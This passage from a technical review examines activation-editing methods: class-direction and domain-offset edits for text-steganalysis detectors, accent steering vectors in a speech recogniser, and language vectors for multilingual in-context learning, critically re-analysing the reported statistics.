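| Meteor | 76.9 → 74.0 | 77.6 → 78.3 | 81 → 93 | 27 → 46 | 54 → 69 |
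| iMEC | 66.8 → 64.1 | 68.0 → 66.9 | – | – | – |

Recall rose in 23 of these 24 tasks without iMEC, and the false-alarm rate rose in 22. The edit almost always made the detector flag more texts, as every positive λ did in the previous section's one-dimensional example.

The share of texts flagged, shown in the last column, largely explains which schemes gained. Half the texts carry a message, so a detector with a well-placed cut-off should usually flag about half. With arithmetic and Huffman coding, the unedited detector flagged fewer than a third, and the edit brought it close to half. With ADG, the detector went from flagging too few texts to flagging too many (61%), and accuracy hardly changed. With Meteor, the detector was already flagging 54%, and the edit raised this to 69% and lowered accuracy. Lei and colleagues interpret the higher F1 as a better balance between the two classes,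 which is right for arithmetic and Huffman coding but not for ADG or Meteor.

The transfer from news to tweets with ADG texts shows most clearly that F1 can be misleading. F1 rose from 65.8% to 71.5% even though accuracy fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. The detector's recall rose from 63% to 92%, but it also wrongly flagged 65% of the tweets without hidden messages, up from 28%.

### A moved threshold or a better direction?

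The class-direction edit changes the weights of a linear head as well as its cut-off, so in principle it can change how the detector ranks texts, not only how many it flags. Moving the cut-off alone shifts recall and false alarms in the same direction, so if recall rises while false alarms fall, the ranking must have changed.

Two transfers with arithmetic coding show the difference:

| Transfer | Accuracy | Recall | False alarms |
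|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets to film reviews | 79.5% → 78.8% | 77.2% → 94.5% | 18.3% → 37.0% |
| News to film reviews | 50.1% → 63.0% | 13.2% → 34.1% | 13.0% → 8.2% |

On the transfer from tweets, the detector caught 17 more of every 100 message-carrying texts and wrongly flagged 19 more of every 100 cover texts. Lowering the cut-off would also raise both rates. The detector may also have become somewhat better at ranking message-carrying texts above cover texts, since d′, the discrimination measure used in the earthquake example, rose from 1.65 to 1.93. But d′ assumes that scores in both classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, and nobody has checked that here.

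Before the edit, the detector transferred from news flagged reviews with and without hidden messages at the same rate. Afterwards, it flagged more of the reviews with messages and fewer of those without. Changing the cut-off could not have raised one rate and lowered the other, so turning the weights towards the class direction must have improved the ranking. The edited detector still missed two thirds of the messages.

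Among the 24 tasks, only Meteor from tweets to news also shows this second pattern, and the changes there are small (recall from 88% to 92%, false alarms from 38% to 37%). For Meteor from tweets to film reviews, recall instead fell from 96% to 88% and false alarms rose slightly, so the edit made the ranking worse.

Even large gains in accuracy can come mainly from moving the cut-off. For Huffman coding, going from news to tweets, the edit raised accuracy from 67.0% to 77.9%, the biggest gain for that scheme. The unedited detector had a recall of only 38% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.44. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector with that d′ would reach about 76% accuracy with the best cut-off, so the edit added perhaps a point and a half beyond that.

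A fair test would be to lower the unedited detector's cut-off until it flags as many texts as the edited one, then compare their errors, as Zhou did with the damaged buildings. Lei and colleagues compared the edited detector with the unedited one and with a method that updates the weights, but not with an unedited detector whose cut-off had been lowered. Someone with no target data would not know how far to lower the cut-off, though they would have the same difficulty choosing λ.

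Research on detecting machine-written text has found a similar limit. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) tests six families of interventions meant to stop detectors from wrongly flagging formal human writing. None reduced these false alarms while preserving both the detector's AUROC on familiar data and its ability to recognise text from other generators. Removing the direction responsible for the false alarms from the representations left AUROC unchanged and only exchanged one kind of error for another.

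### Compared with updating the weights

Lei and colleagues also tested entropy minimization, a common form of test-time adaptation. A prediction's entropy is high when the model gives the classes similar probabilities and low when it gives one class most of the probability. For each batch of unlabelled target texts, the method adjusts the model's weights to lower the entropy of its predictions. Without labels, these adjustments depend on the model's current predictions, whether or not they are correct.

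Entropy minimization lowered average accuracy over the 30 tasks to 59.4%, compared with 70.7% for the unmodified classifier and 71.9% with the edit. Average F1 fell to 41.4%. Accuracy improved in only three tasks, each time by less than one point.

The recovered error rates show that in both failures the adapted detector came close to giving every text the same label. When messages were hidden with arithmetic coding and the detector was adapted from news to film reviews, it flagged 2% of the message-carrying texts and almost none of the cover texts. When they were hidden with ADG and the detector was adapted from news to tweets, it flagged 98% of the message-carrying texts and 82% of the cover texts.

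*CAMA* (2026) explains this kind of collapse for models that classify images by comparing them with text. Suppose the model ranks the same class first for every example in a batch. The quickest way to increase its confidence is to raise that class's score, and the paper proves that as entropy falls, the class's average probability must rise. A mild initial bias therefore reinforces itself. With arithmetic coding, Huffman coding and ADG, the unedited steganalysis detector was already biased towards "no message", so it was a poor starting point for a method that relies on the detector's own predictions.

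The edit has the advantage that it cannot collapse in this way, because λ and v stay fixed however many target texts are processed. But the comparison does not show that editing activations is generally better than updating weights. The entropy-minimization baseline is a modified version of TTALS, an earlier steganalysis method that starts from a pre-trained language model without source training. Lei and colleagues applied its update to a source-trained classifier so that all methods had the same starting point. They used a single learning rate for this baseline but chose the edit's coefficient separately for each hiding scheme.

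Luo and colleagues also improved a detector using unlabelled target texts. They had the detector label the texts, retrained it on the labels it was most confident about, and gradually added less certain ones. With one hidden bit per word, this raised average accuracy from 84.4% to 86.5%. The 2.1-point gain is slightly larger than the domain offset's gain on SANet, though the two experiments used different hiding schemes. Unlike the class-direction edit, this method required target texts in advance.

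### Who chose λ, and with what data?

The class-direction edit needs a coefficient that the source data alone cannot determine. Lei and colleagues searched from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 and picked one value for each hiding scheme, but they do not say which data they used to compare the candidates. This matters because a search over 101 values per scheme could easily fit the coefficient to the target data, and the average gain in accuracy is only 1.1 points.

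If they compared candidates on source data, the experiment is a proper test of domain generalization. But it is hard to see why λ = 5.0 would perform best on that data. It multiplies each text's distance from the cover mean by six, and training had already fitted the boundary to the source data. In the one-dimensional example of the previous section, λ = 5 would lower source accuracy from 84.1% to 76.6%. A real detector may separate its source texts so well that many values of λ give nearly the same accuracy, but then source accuracy would provide little basis for choosing among them.

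If they used labelled target data to choose the strength, the large coefficients make sense and the reported gains are probably too high. The limitations section lists choosing the strength "under a fully target-free setting" as an open problem, which suggests that the current choice used some information about the target.

The iMEC result fits neither account well. The search included λ = 0, which leaves every representation unchanged, so choosing λ to maximise average target accuracy or average target F1 on the reported tests would have done at least as well as no edit on that measure. But Lei and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for iMEC, which scored lower than no edit on both averages. They therefore probably did not use those averages to choose λ. They may have used a smaller validation set, a different criterion or a separately trained classifier.

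The experiments give the detector a coefficient matched to each scheme, and these values differ by a factor of fifty. In practice, a warden who intercepts a letter doesn't know which scheme, if any, the sender used. The detector would need one coefficient for all schemes or some way of guessing the scheme first.

### Why the edit failed on iMEC

On average, the edit lowered accuracy on iMEC from 66.84% to 64.12% and F1 from 67.99% to 66.86%. Lei and colleagues suggest that iMEC leaves only a weak difference between cover and message-carrying texts because it is designed to keep the two distributions close. The class direction computed from the source would then mostly reflect the source's topics, vocabulary and other characteristics. A text's position along that direction would reveal little about hidden messages in another domain, so exaggerating it would not help.

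The explanation is plausible but needs a qualification. iMEC makes message-carrying text statistically identical to other text from the same language model. The usual experimental protocol, as Yan and colleagues describe it, takes the cover texts from the collections themselves, which were written by people. If iMEC's guarantee holds exactly, the hidden message leaves no trace, and the detector can only pick up that a machine wrote the text. The unedited classifier's 66.8% would then measure how well it detects machine-written text. Yan and colleagues make the wider criticism that security proofs compare hidden-message text with model output, which doesn't ensure that the text will pass as human. The direction that separates human from machine writing might well differ between news and Twitter, which would also account for the failure.

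Neither explanation accounts for the size of the changes. With λ = 0.1, the edit increases each text's distance from the cover mean along v by a tenth. Yet on the transfer from news to tweets, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 61.0%. If the classes were balanced, recall rose from 56% to 84% and false alarms from 13% to 62%, so about half of all innocent tweets changed from unflagged to flagged. On the transfer from film reviews to news, recall instead fell from 85% to 51% and false alarms from 38% to 6%.

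If the head's weights point along v, a 10% stretch can newly flag only texts that were already more than nine tenths of the way from the cover mean to the boundary. Half the innocent tweets would have to lie in that narrow band. A head pointing in another direction allows larger changes if the target texts lie very far from the source along v and other parts of the score had been cancelling the effect of that distance. That is possible, but the result could also come from a difference between two training runs or an error in the numbers.

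One of the domain-offset results gives more reason for caution. For SANet with the edit on iMEC texts, from news to film reviews, Lei and colleagues report an accuracy of 70.65% and an F1 of 79.22%. With balanced classes, these figures imply an impossible recall of 112%. The highest F1 compatible with that accuracy is 77.3%, even if the detector catches every message. For both figures to be right, at least 56% of the test texts would have to carry a message. In the class-direction experiments, every accuracy except those for iMEC is a multiple of 0.05 points, as it would be with 2,000 test texts. Either the iMEC test sets had a different size and class balance or at least one figure is wrong. In either case, the reported average accuracy falls, but the error rates behind it are uncertain.

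Lei and colleagues acknowledge that both edits rely on mean representations, and that a single vector for a whole domain can miss finer differences. They expect the edits to work less well when hidden messages leave different traces in the two domains, or when those traces are hard to separate from topic and style. They also want the method tested on more domains, hiding schemes and language models.

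### When hidden messages are rare

Yan and colleagues point out that accuracy and F1 suit experiments in which the two classes are about equally common. On social media, though, fewer than 1% of texts carry hidden messages, according to *FADRW* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, false alarms matter far more than in a balanced test.

Suppose 1% of film reviews carry a message and the detector's error rates stay as they were for arithmetic coding. After training on tweets, about 4.1% of the reviews flagged by the unedited detector would carry a message. The edit would lower this to 2.5%, because false alarms double while recall grows by less than a quarter. After training on news, the edit would raise the figure from 1.0%, no better than flagging at random, to 4.0%. The edit still helps the news-trained detector when messages are rare because it improved how that detector ranks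 reviews. For the tweet-trained detector, it mainly traded missed messages for false alarms, so anyone checking the flagged reviews would have to read more ordinary ones for each hidden message found.

When hidden messages are rare in the target domain, the class-mix problem affects the domain offset again. If the detector was trained on balanced classes, subtracting the offset would push cover texts towards the message-carrying class. A user could avoid this by computing the source mean from cover texts alone, since nearly all the target texts are cover texts too. This requires source labels, which the detector's training data already include.

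## Recognising accented speech

A speech recogniser outputs a sentence, so there is no single cut-off for an edit to move, and researchers can only find out whether an edit helps by running experiments. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the recogniser inserts many words.

Recent systems still recognise some accents less accurately than others. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on role-played telephone calls in 14 English accents. The most accurate model had a word error rate of 5.0% for general American speakers, 6.9% for Canadians and 11.1% for Scots.

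In *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Speech Foundation Models*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such errors in Qwen2-Audio-7B without retraining it. They edited the hidden representations in the model's audio encoder, whose 32 layers turn a recording into a sequence of vectors, one for each short time step. A projector then converts these vectors into a form that the language model can take as input, and the language model produces the transcript.

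### Building the accent vector

For each accent, Sun and colleagues paired recordings of the same sentence, one by a speaker of standard English and one by a speaker with the accent. They averaged each recording's activations over time at a given layer, averaged the results within each group, and subtracted:

d = μ(standard) − μ(accented)

If standard speech represents the source domain and accented speech is the target, d is the negative of the domain offset, so adding d is the same as subtracting the offset.

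The average difference within pairs equals the difference between the two group averages. Pairing matters only because it puts the same sentences in both groups, so that d doesn't reflect differences in what the speakers said. It also makes the method harder to apply than an ordinary domain offset, because it requires recordings with identical transcripts.

Before using the vector, Sun and colleagues scaled it to length 1. They then added it, multiplied by a strength α, at every time step of one layer:

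h′ = h + α d/‖d‖

Here α is the distance each activation moves, whereas in the earlier formulas it was a multiple of the measured offset. The activations at every time step move equally, whether the speaker is pronouncing a vowel or a consonant, or pausing. An accent changes some sounds much more than others, but d contains only the average of those changes. Any correction specific to one sound has to come from how later layers respond to the shift.

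The experiments covered eight accents. Scottish, South African, Canadian, Irish and Northern Irish speakers came from the VCTK collection, which also supplied the standard speech for comparison. Speakers whose first language was Hindi, Arabic or Spanish came from L2-ARCTIC. For these three, the standard speech came from CMU ARCTIC, whose speakers read the same sentences.

### Scoring each layer's sensitivity to accent

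Sun and colleagues first looked for the layers where accent matters most. They added d, at its full length, to an accented recording at one layer and let the remaining layers and the projector run. After averaging the projector's output over time, they measured how much closer it had come to the output for the standard recording of the same sentence:

gain = cos(edited accented, standard) − cos(accented, standard)

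The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge.

Two speakers also differ in voice and rhythm, so a vector computed from their recordings can bring their representations closer even if they have the same accent. To measure this effect, Sun and colleagues repeated the procedure with pairs who shared an accent. A layer's sensitivity is the average gain for standard–accented pairs minus the average gain for same-accent pairs, with negative results set to zero. They used 1,000 standard–accented pairs and 500 same-accent pairs for each accent, and averaged the score over edits in both directions.

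The control cannot remove every difference unrelated to accent. For Hindi, Arabic and Spanish, all the standard recordings came from one collection and all the accented ones from another, so d may include differences in microphones and rooms. Both recordings in a same-accent pair come from the same collection, so subtracting their gain does not remove the effect of any such differences from the score.

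On VCTK, sensitivity was low up to layer 14, rose to a small peak near layer 15, and was highest from layer 21 onwards. The L2-ARCTIC accents followed a similar but more erratic pattern. Sun and colleagues conclude in their abstract that accent information is concentrated in a narrow band of middle layers, but their sensitivity score is highest in the later layers. A late edit passes through few remaining layers, so it reaches the projector almost unchanged and can raise the similarity almost automatically. The score also averages over time, so it ignores the order of sounds, which a transcript depends on.

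### Which layer and how strong an edit

For the recognition tests, Sun and colleagues used 80% of the speakers to build the vectors and the other 20% for testing, with no sentence in both sets. They computed each vector from 1,000 pairs. They then tried every layer with α = 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, a total of 128 settings per accent, typically on 200 test utterances.

Edits in layers 0 to 14 changed little. Edits in layers 15 to 19 reduced the word error rate most, and most consistently, by up to about 30 percentage points for some native accents and about 5 for the non-native ones. Edits in later layers gave unstable results, and editing the last layer, layer 31, severely worsened recognition. It added about 400 percentage points to the word error rate for the three non-native accents, so the model was writing several extra words for every word spoken.

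The best layer also depended on the strength of the edit. For native accents, the late layers worked better than the middle ones at α = 2, but the middle layers worked better at α = 5. Since 5 was the largest value tested, the best strength may be higher. Stronger edits also made performance collapse from around layer 27.

Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Speech-Language Models*, found a similar trade-off between depth and strength in the language model of Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions. Their vectors, which represented tasks such as transcription, worked best in layers 10 to 16, and edits in deeper layers needed less strength. They attribute this to the normalization in each layer, which weakens early edits more because they pass through more layers.

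One way to limit the damage from a strong edit is to keep the activation's length unchanged. Yang and Hansen (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, do this when they remove an accent from synthetic speech. They subtract the accent vector and then rescale the result:

h′ = (h − αv) × ‖h‖/‖h − αv‖

For example, subtracting (3, 0) from (3, 4) gives (0, 4), which the last step stretches from length 4 to the original length of 5, giving (0, 5). The edit can still turn the activation in a completely different direction, but it cannot change its length. Before a linear head, such an edit would no longer be equivalent to moving the cut-off, because the scaling factor differs from input to input.

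Sun and colleagues added their vector without this rescaling, so longer activations may have contributed to the late-layer damage. *SALSA* (Yegorova, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) used the same rescaling in the encoder of Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, with vectors trained on transcribed speech. In most of its tests, most of the benefit came from editing the upper encoder layers. Some edits to late layers can therefore help, although the *SALSA* vectors also differed from the accent vectors in other ways.

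### Compared with fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues also compared steering with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights. They don't name the fine-tuning method, but Herron, Colagrande and colleagues (2026) describe it as LoRA in *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR*. The table gives word error rates in percent.

| Accent | Training pairs for fine-tuning | No change | Steering | Fine-tuning |
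|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African | 44 | 29.86 | 4.35 | 27.10 |
| Northern Irish | 49 | 36.27 | 6.64 | 31.57 |
| Canadian | 51 | 37.27 | 3.47 | 32.60 |
| Irish | 87 | 31.91 | 6.41 | 30.28 |
| Scottish | 197 | 26.72 | 6.80 | 9.25 |
| Hindi | 790 | 14.26 | 10.22 | 7.82 |
| Spanish | 796 | 15.31 | 9.39 | 8.61 |
| Arabic | 802 | 18.13 | 10.07 | 7.20 |

Steering worked better than fine-tuning for all five accents with fewer than 200 training pairs, and fine-tuning worked better for the three with about 800. Sun and colleagues conclude that steering is the better choice when data are scarce. However, the three accents with more data are also non-native and come from a different collection, so these differences could also explain the reversal. The Scottish result supports the authors' explanation, because fine-tuning worked far better for that accent, with 197 pairs, than for accents from the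 same collection with 87 or fewer.

The scarcity, however, was partly due to the design. According to the DataCite record for VCTK, each speaker read about 400 sentences, but most differed from speaker to speaker. Everyone read only two short passages in common, which leaves few sentences for matched pairs. Fine-tuning needs only recordings with transcripts, so a single Canadian speaker would have supplied several times the 51 examples it received.

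The steering vectors used 1,000 sampled pairs for every accent. That may overstate their advantage, because one accented recording can be paired with many standard speakers. Sun and colleagues don't report how many distinct recordings went into each vector. A fair comparison would use the same accented speakers for both methods and fine-tune on all of those speakers' recordings.

### How the test utterances were chosen

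The starting error rates in the table are far higher than expected for people reading newspaper sentences aloud. They are high because Sun and colleagues drew half of each test set from utterances the unedited model had transcribed perfectly and half from utterances in which it had made at least one mistake. They did this to avoid a test that was too easy or too hard. This makes the original model look worse than it is in ordinary use and favours any method that changes the model's output.

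Suppose a recogniser makes mistakes in one utterance out of ten and gets 75% of the words wrong in each of those. Its error rate on ordinary speech is 7.5%. On a test set split equally between utterances it got wrong and utterances it got right, its error rate is 37.5%, about the same as the Canadian figure. A second recogniser that is equally accurate but fails on unrelated utterances would have an error rate of 7.5% on the same test set, an apparent improvement of 30 points with no real gain. An edited model shares many of its errors with the original, so the apparent improvement would be smaller in practice, but nobody knows how much smaller. A lightly fine-tuned model may share even more of them, which would put fine-tuning at a disadvantage in this test.

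Sun and colleagues report only the combined rate for the two halves. In the worst case for steering, all the remaining errors are in utterances that the original model got right. If both halves contain the same number of words, steering would then help Canadian speakers in ordinary use only if the original model made mistakes in more than 8.5% of their utterances. For Hindi speakers, that threshold is 42%. The true distribution of errors is probably less extreme, but the Canadian gain is much more certain than the Hindi one.

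It is also doubtful that the large gains come from correcting an accent. All 12 recognisers that Beck and colleagues tested did better on Canadian than on Scottish speech, yet here, of the five native groups, the Canadians started with the highest error rate and the Scots with the lowest. Since half the Canadian utterances started with no errors, the other half must have had an error rate of about 75%. Errors on that scale look more like a breakdown of transcription, in which the model leaves out most of a sentence or keeps producing text after it ends. Baroudi and colleagues found that their transcription vector helped Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct partly by making it refuse or misunderstand the task less often. An accent vector might work similarly.

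Substituting a random vector of the same length would test whether the accent vector lowers the error rate because of its direction. Sun and colleagues report no such test, and they used their same-accent control only for the sensitivity score. Baroudi and colleagues did run this test and found that, with a prompt, their transcription vector lowered the average word error rate on read English from 4.18% to 3.75%, while a random vector raised it to 4.31%. This is good evidence for their vector, but the test involved a different part of the model and used test sets that were not selected for errors.

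The choice of layer and strength probably inflates the results further. Sun and colleagues describe no separate validation data, and the gains in the table are about as large as the best in their sweep, so they appear to have picked the best of the 128 settings using the same utterances on which they report results. Selecting the setting this way could hardly produce a 30-point gain by itself, but it could account for much of the 4-point gain for Hindi.

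The non-native results also depend on very few speakers. *Analyzing the Impact of Accent on English Speech* (2025) describes L2-ARCTIC as having four speakers for each first language, so holding out 20% of them leaves about one test speaker per accent. The accented speech used to compute each vector would then come from three speakers, too few for their individual voices to average out.

### A test without matched sentences

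Herron and colleagues tried a similar method on three other speech recognisers, including a small version of Whisper. They used L2-ARCTIC and a collection of smart-speaker commands from 1,038 people, and did not match the sentences because most collections don't allow it. To give the method the best chance, they chose the layer and strength that worked best after seeing the results. Even so, the vectors barely changed the character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words.

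Herron and colleagues conclude that the method fails without matched sentences. But they did not test a matched version, and L2-ARCTIC is poorly suited to showing the effect of matching. Texas A&M University, which hosts the collection, notes that most of its speakers read the same full set of about 1,130 sentences. Differences in wording should therefore largely average out even without matching, yet the vectors did no better on L2-ARCTIC. The failure could be due to the different models or to the test data, since Herron and colleagues used held-out utterances without selecting half of them for errors.

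A fixed vector can still help these recognisers if it is learned through training. Herron and colleagues froze the models' weights and trained one vector per layer to reduce transcription errors. On the smart-speaker commands, using one set of vectors for all speakers lowered the character error rate of HuBERT-large, one of the three models, from 5.84% to 4.14%. Using separate sets for groups of similar-sounding speakers lowered it to 3.50%. Adding a constant to the activations was therefore enough to remove many errors, but the difference between group averages was not the right constant. Training the vectors required transcribed speech from the new domain, as fine-tuning does.

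## Answering questions in other languages from English examples

Translation makes it easy to obtain texts that differ only in language. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) used translated texts to compute an edit vector for each of 19 languages.

The setting is in-context learning, in which a language model's prompt contains a few worked examples followed by a new question. Good examples are easiest to find in English, so people often put English examples before a question in another language, which can lower accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answered 66.7% of a set of Swahili maths questions correctly with Swahili examples, but 56.0% with English ones.

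### Moving the examples towards the question

Kirtane and Huang built texts that each contained six questions with their answers, in English and in the other language. They ran both versions through the frozen model, averaged the hidden representations at one layer over all tokens and all texts, and subtracted:

v = μ(other language) − μ(English)

If English is the source domain and the other language is the target, v is the domain offset. The edit in the earlier cases moved target inputs towards the source, but the basic version here moves the source towards the target, because it adds αv to the English examples and leaves the question unchanged.

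A vector averaged over all tokens can capture differences other than language. In the maths texts, both versions have the worked reasoning in English. A Bengali question usually takes more tokens than its English original, so questions make up a larger share of the Bengali version. The vector then includes part of the difference between questions and reasoning, much as a domain offset includes part of the class direction when class proportions differ between domains.

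The experiments covered Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B), on three data sets:

- MGSM: school maths problems, here in 12 languages;
- MSVAMP: simpler arithmetic problems, in nine languages;
- XNLI: pairs of sentences in 14 languages, for which the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

Kirtane and Huang split each data set into parts for computing the vector, choosing the settings (validation) and testing. For MGSM these parts had 83, 83 and 84 questions per language, and for the other two data sets 333, 333 and 334. A question went into the same part in every language, so no test question influenced a vector through its translation. For each language they searched 96 settings, which combined six layers, four strengths (0.5, 1, 2 and 3) and four sets of token positions: the examples, the single token at the end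 of the examples, the question, or the whole prompt. If no setting beat the unedited model on the validation questions, they left the model unedited.

### How much accuracy improved

The table gives average accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

| Data set | English examples | English examples, edited | Examples in several languages | Examples in the question's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 61.01 | 65.87 | 63.19 | 68.16 |
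| XNLI | 61.38 | 64.31 | 61.68 | 65.04 |
| MSVAMP | 65.84 | 68.60 | 68.66 | 70.06 |

The edit closed between 65% and 80% of the performance gap between English examples and examples in the question's language. Mixing languages in the examples, which Tu, Xue and Shi analyse in *Blessing of Multilinguality*, did as well as the edit on MSVAMP but worse on the other two data sets. This approach needs no access to the model's activations, but it does require examples in those languages. On the two Qwen models, the edit raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 2.9 points.

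Kirtane and Huang repeated the MGSM experiment with three random seeds to check how much the result depended on chance. The seeds changed the examples in the prompt and the questions used to compute the vector. The mean gain was 5.29 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.04 to 7.77.

That interval does not account for how they chose the settings. They write that they used the validation questions, but for all 12 languages the reported MGSM score equals the highest test score they list for any of the four positions. Two or more positions tie for the top score in eight languages, which makes this less surprising, but choosing positions at random would still produce such a match only about once in 16,000 attempts. Choosing with validation data should do much better than chance, but 83 questions are few, and the test results may have influenced the choice.

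Results are more reliable when fewer settings are chosen separately for each language. Editing only the examples in every language, but choosing the layer and strength for each, gave 64.78% accuracy on MGSM, a gain of 3.8 points. Using the same settings for all languages (layer 5, strength 1, examples only) gave 63.00%, a gain of 2.0 points. Shared settings also raised accuracy by 1.5 points on XNLI and 1.6 on MSVAMP.

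### Vectors from the wrong language

Kirtane and Huang tested whether the gain depends on the vector's direction by replacing each language's vector with another language's vector or a random one. They rescaled each replacement to the original vector's length and searched for settings in the same way. The random result is an average over three draws.

| Vector added, MGSM, Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | Gain in points | Extra correct answers out of 1,008 |
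|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.01% | – | – |
| most distant language | 62.10% | 1.1 | 11 |
| random | 62.43% | 1.4 | 14 |
| nearest language | 63.59% | 2.6 | 26 |
| own language | 65.87% | 4.9 | 49 |

Each language has 84 test questions, so one answer changes its score by 1.2 points. The averages cover 1,008 answers, but the same 84 questions are repeated in all 12 languages, so they contain less information than answers to 1,008 different questions would.

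A random vector produced 1.4 of the 4.9 points, so 3.4 points, or about 70% of the gain, depend on the direction. This comparison is more trustworthy than the one with no edit, because any advantage that the search gives to every vector should also appear in the random result. The language's own vector beat the random ones in 10 of the 12 languages, and in eight it was the best or joint best of all 12 language vectors. The confidence interval above compares the edit with no edit, and Kirtane and Huang give none for the comparison with random vectors. Their figures imply an interval of roughly 1.3 to 5.6 points if the languages are treated as independent, but the real uncertainty is probably larger because the languages share their questions.

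The evidence that a related language's vector helps is much weaker. The nearest language's vector beat the random ones by only 1.2 points on average, and almost all of that gain came from German, edited with the French vector, and Galician, edited with the Catalan one. Across the other ten languages, the average difference was 0.04 points. Kirtane and Huang conclude that performance follows linguistic proximity, but they chose the nearest language by the angle between vectors at layer 10, and the language chosen was often unrelated. For Basque it was Swahili, whose vector lowered accuracy, and for Swahili it was Catalan, whose vector worked nearly as well as Swahili's own.

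The most distant language's vector did no better than a random one, even though language vectors have a lot in common. Kirtane and Huang found that the vectors of Turkish, Basque and Japanese, which have no known common ancestor, are only about 0.3 apart in cosine distance at layer 10, while random vectors are about 1 apart. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) also finds a component that vectors from different language families share. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) compares the 400 dimensions (out of 4,096) most specific to each language and finds that Chinese and Japanese share 193 and Chinese and French share 105. Chance would give about 39. A distant language's vector should therefore have beaten a random one if moving the examples away from English were enough. The benefit on MGSM seems to depend on the part of the vector that unrelated languages do not share.

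The vector's direction mattered less on XNLI. Random vectors raised Llama's accuracy from 61.38% to 63.37%, about two thirds of the gain from the language vectors. The share was nearly three quarters on Qwen2.5-7B and a third on Qwen2.5-14B. Kirtane and Huang suggest that the search over settings can partly adapt even a random direction to the task. These random vectors all had length 1, so the comparison is less exact than the one on MGSM. Still, these results mean the 70% figure applies only to one model on one data set.

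### Vectors from other texts

If v represented only the language, the texts used to compute it should not matter. Kirtane and Huang tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by computing vectors on one data set and applying them to another. The averages cover only the languages that both data sets contain, so the starting accuracies differ.

| Vector from | Tested on | No edit | This vector | Vector from the tested data set |
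|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | MGSM | 73.64% | 77.04% | 76.53% |
| MSVAMP | MGSM | 71.69% | 72.22% | 74.34% |
| MGSM | XNLI | 75.19% | 75.96% | 75.92% |
| MSVAMP | XNLI | 75.19% | 74.04% | 75.92% |
| MGSM | MSVAMP | 75.18% | 75.18% | 76.68% |
| XNLI | MSVAMP | 76.05% | 75.83% | 77.63% |

Two of the six transfers kept the whole gain, one kept a fifth of it, and the other three gave no gain or a loss. Similarity between the tasks does not explain which transfers worked. MGSM and MSVAMP both consist of maths problems, yet vectors from one achieved little on the other, while XNLI vectors worked as well on MGSM as MGSM's own vectors did. Calling the vectors reusable across tasks therefore overstates the results. Vectors for steering a model's behaviour can also fail on a new data set.

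In a stricter test, both the vectors and the settings came from MathOctopus, another multilingual maths collection, and MGSM was used only to test Llama. Accuracy over nine languages rose from 63.5% to 65.9%. This was slightly more than half the gain when everything came from MGSM, which took accuracy to 67.9%. With the edit, 18 more of the 756 answers were correct, and German and Swahili accounted for 17 of those.

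Vectors from general text did worse. Kirtane and Huang computed some from FLORES, a collection of everyday sentences translated into about 200 languages. These vectors raised Llama's accuracy by 1.0 point on MGSM, less than the random vectors did, and by 0.7 points on MSVAMP. On XNLI they lowered it by 2.5 points. A good vector apparently has to come from text that resembles the examples in the prompt, which suggests that it contains more than just which language the text is in.

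### Separating language from content

FLORES vectors work much better for controlling which language a model answers in. Models sometimes reply in the wrong language, a fault called language confusion. In *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) remove the content of the sentences from vectors, then use those vectors to correct the fault.

They average a model's representations over all FLORES sentences in each language l, which gives a mean mₗ at every layer. This mean reflects the language, but also what the sentences are about and everything else that the languages have in common. Because the sentences are translations of each other, Sterz and colleagues take the average over all languages, c, as an estimate of the common part, and subtract it:

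rₗ = mₗ − c

Suppose three languages have the means (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1). Subtracting their average, (10, 0), removes the large first number they share and leaves the vectors (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1). Adding the raw mean (10, 1) to a representation would mostly add content.

When the prompt is in one language and the answer should be in another, ReCoVeR adds a multiple of the difference between the two vectors:

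r(answer) − r(prompt) = (m(answer) − c) − (m(prompt) − c) = m(answer) − m(prompt)

The average cancels, leaving an ordinary difference of means. When English is the prompt language, this difference has the same form as Kirtane and Huang's vector. Subtracting the average changes the direction only when the edit moves towards one language without moving away from another.

Sterz and colleagues scale the vector to a fixed length and add it at every layer to all tokens except the first. In one test, they asked Llama 3.1 questions in seven languages and requested each answer in a language other than the question's. The share of lines in the requested language rose from 33.1% to 93.7%, and the share of correct answers from 16.6% to 25.4%. An answer counted as correct only if it was in the requested language, so the second increase doesn't show that the content of the answers improved.

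A multiple-choice exam is a cleaner measure because the model replies with only a letter. On translations of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the edit changed Llama's accuracy by at most 0.4 points in any of five languages. An earlier method, which edits only the dimensions most sensitive to language, reduced language confusion but lowered Llama's accuracy on questions answered in the prompt's language from 64.4% to 52.8%. ReCoVeR lowered it only to 61.3%.

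Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) also found little improvement in accuracy from FLORES vectors in a study of cultural knowledge, *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*. They computed each language's vector by subtracting the mean over all other languages from that language's mean. With equal amounts of text in each of L languages, this equals L/(L − 1) times rₗ, so it points in the same direction as ReCoVeR's vector. The edits raised accuracy by up to 1.5 points for some combinations of language and region and lowered it for others, and no configuration gained as much as half a point on average. In Qwen2.5-72B, random vectors had almost no effect, so the direction of the language vectors did influence the answers, but their effects varied more and included some clear losses.

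### Moving the other way

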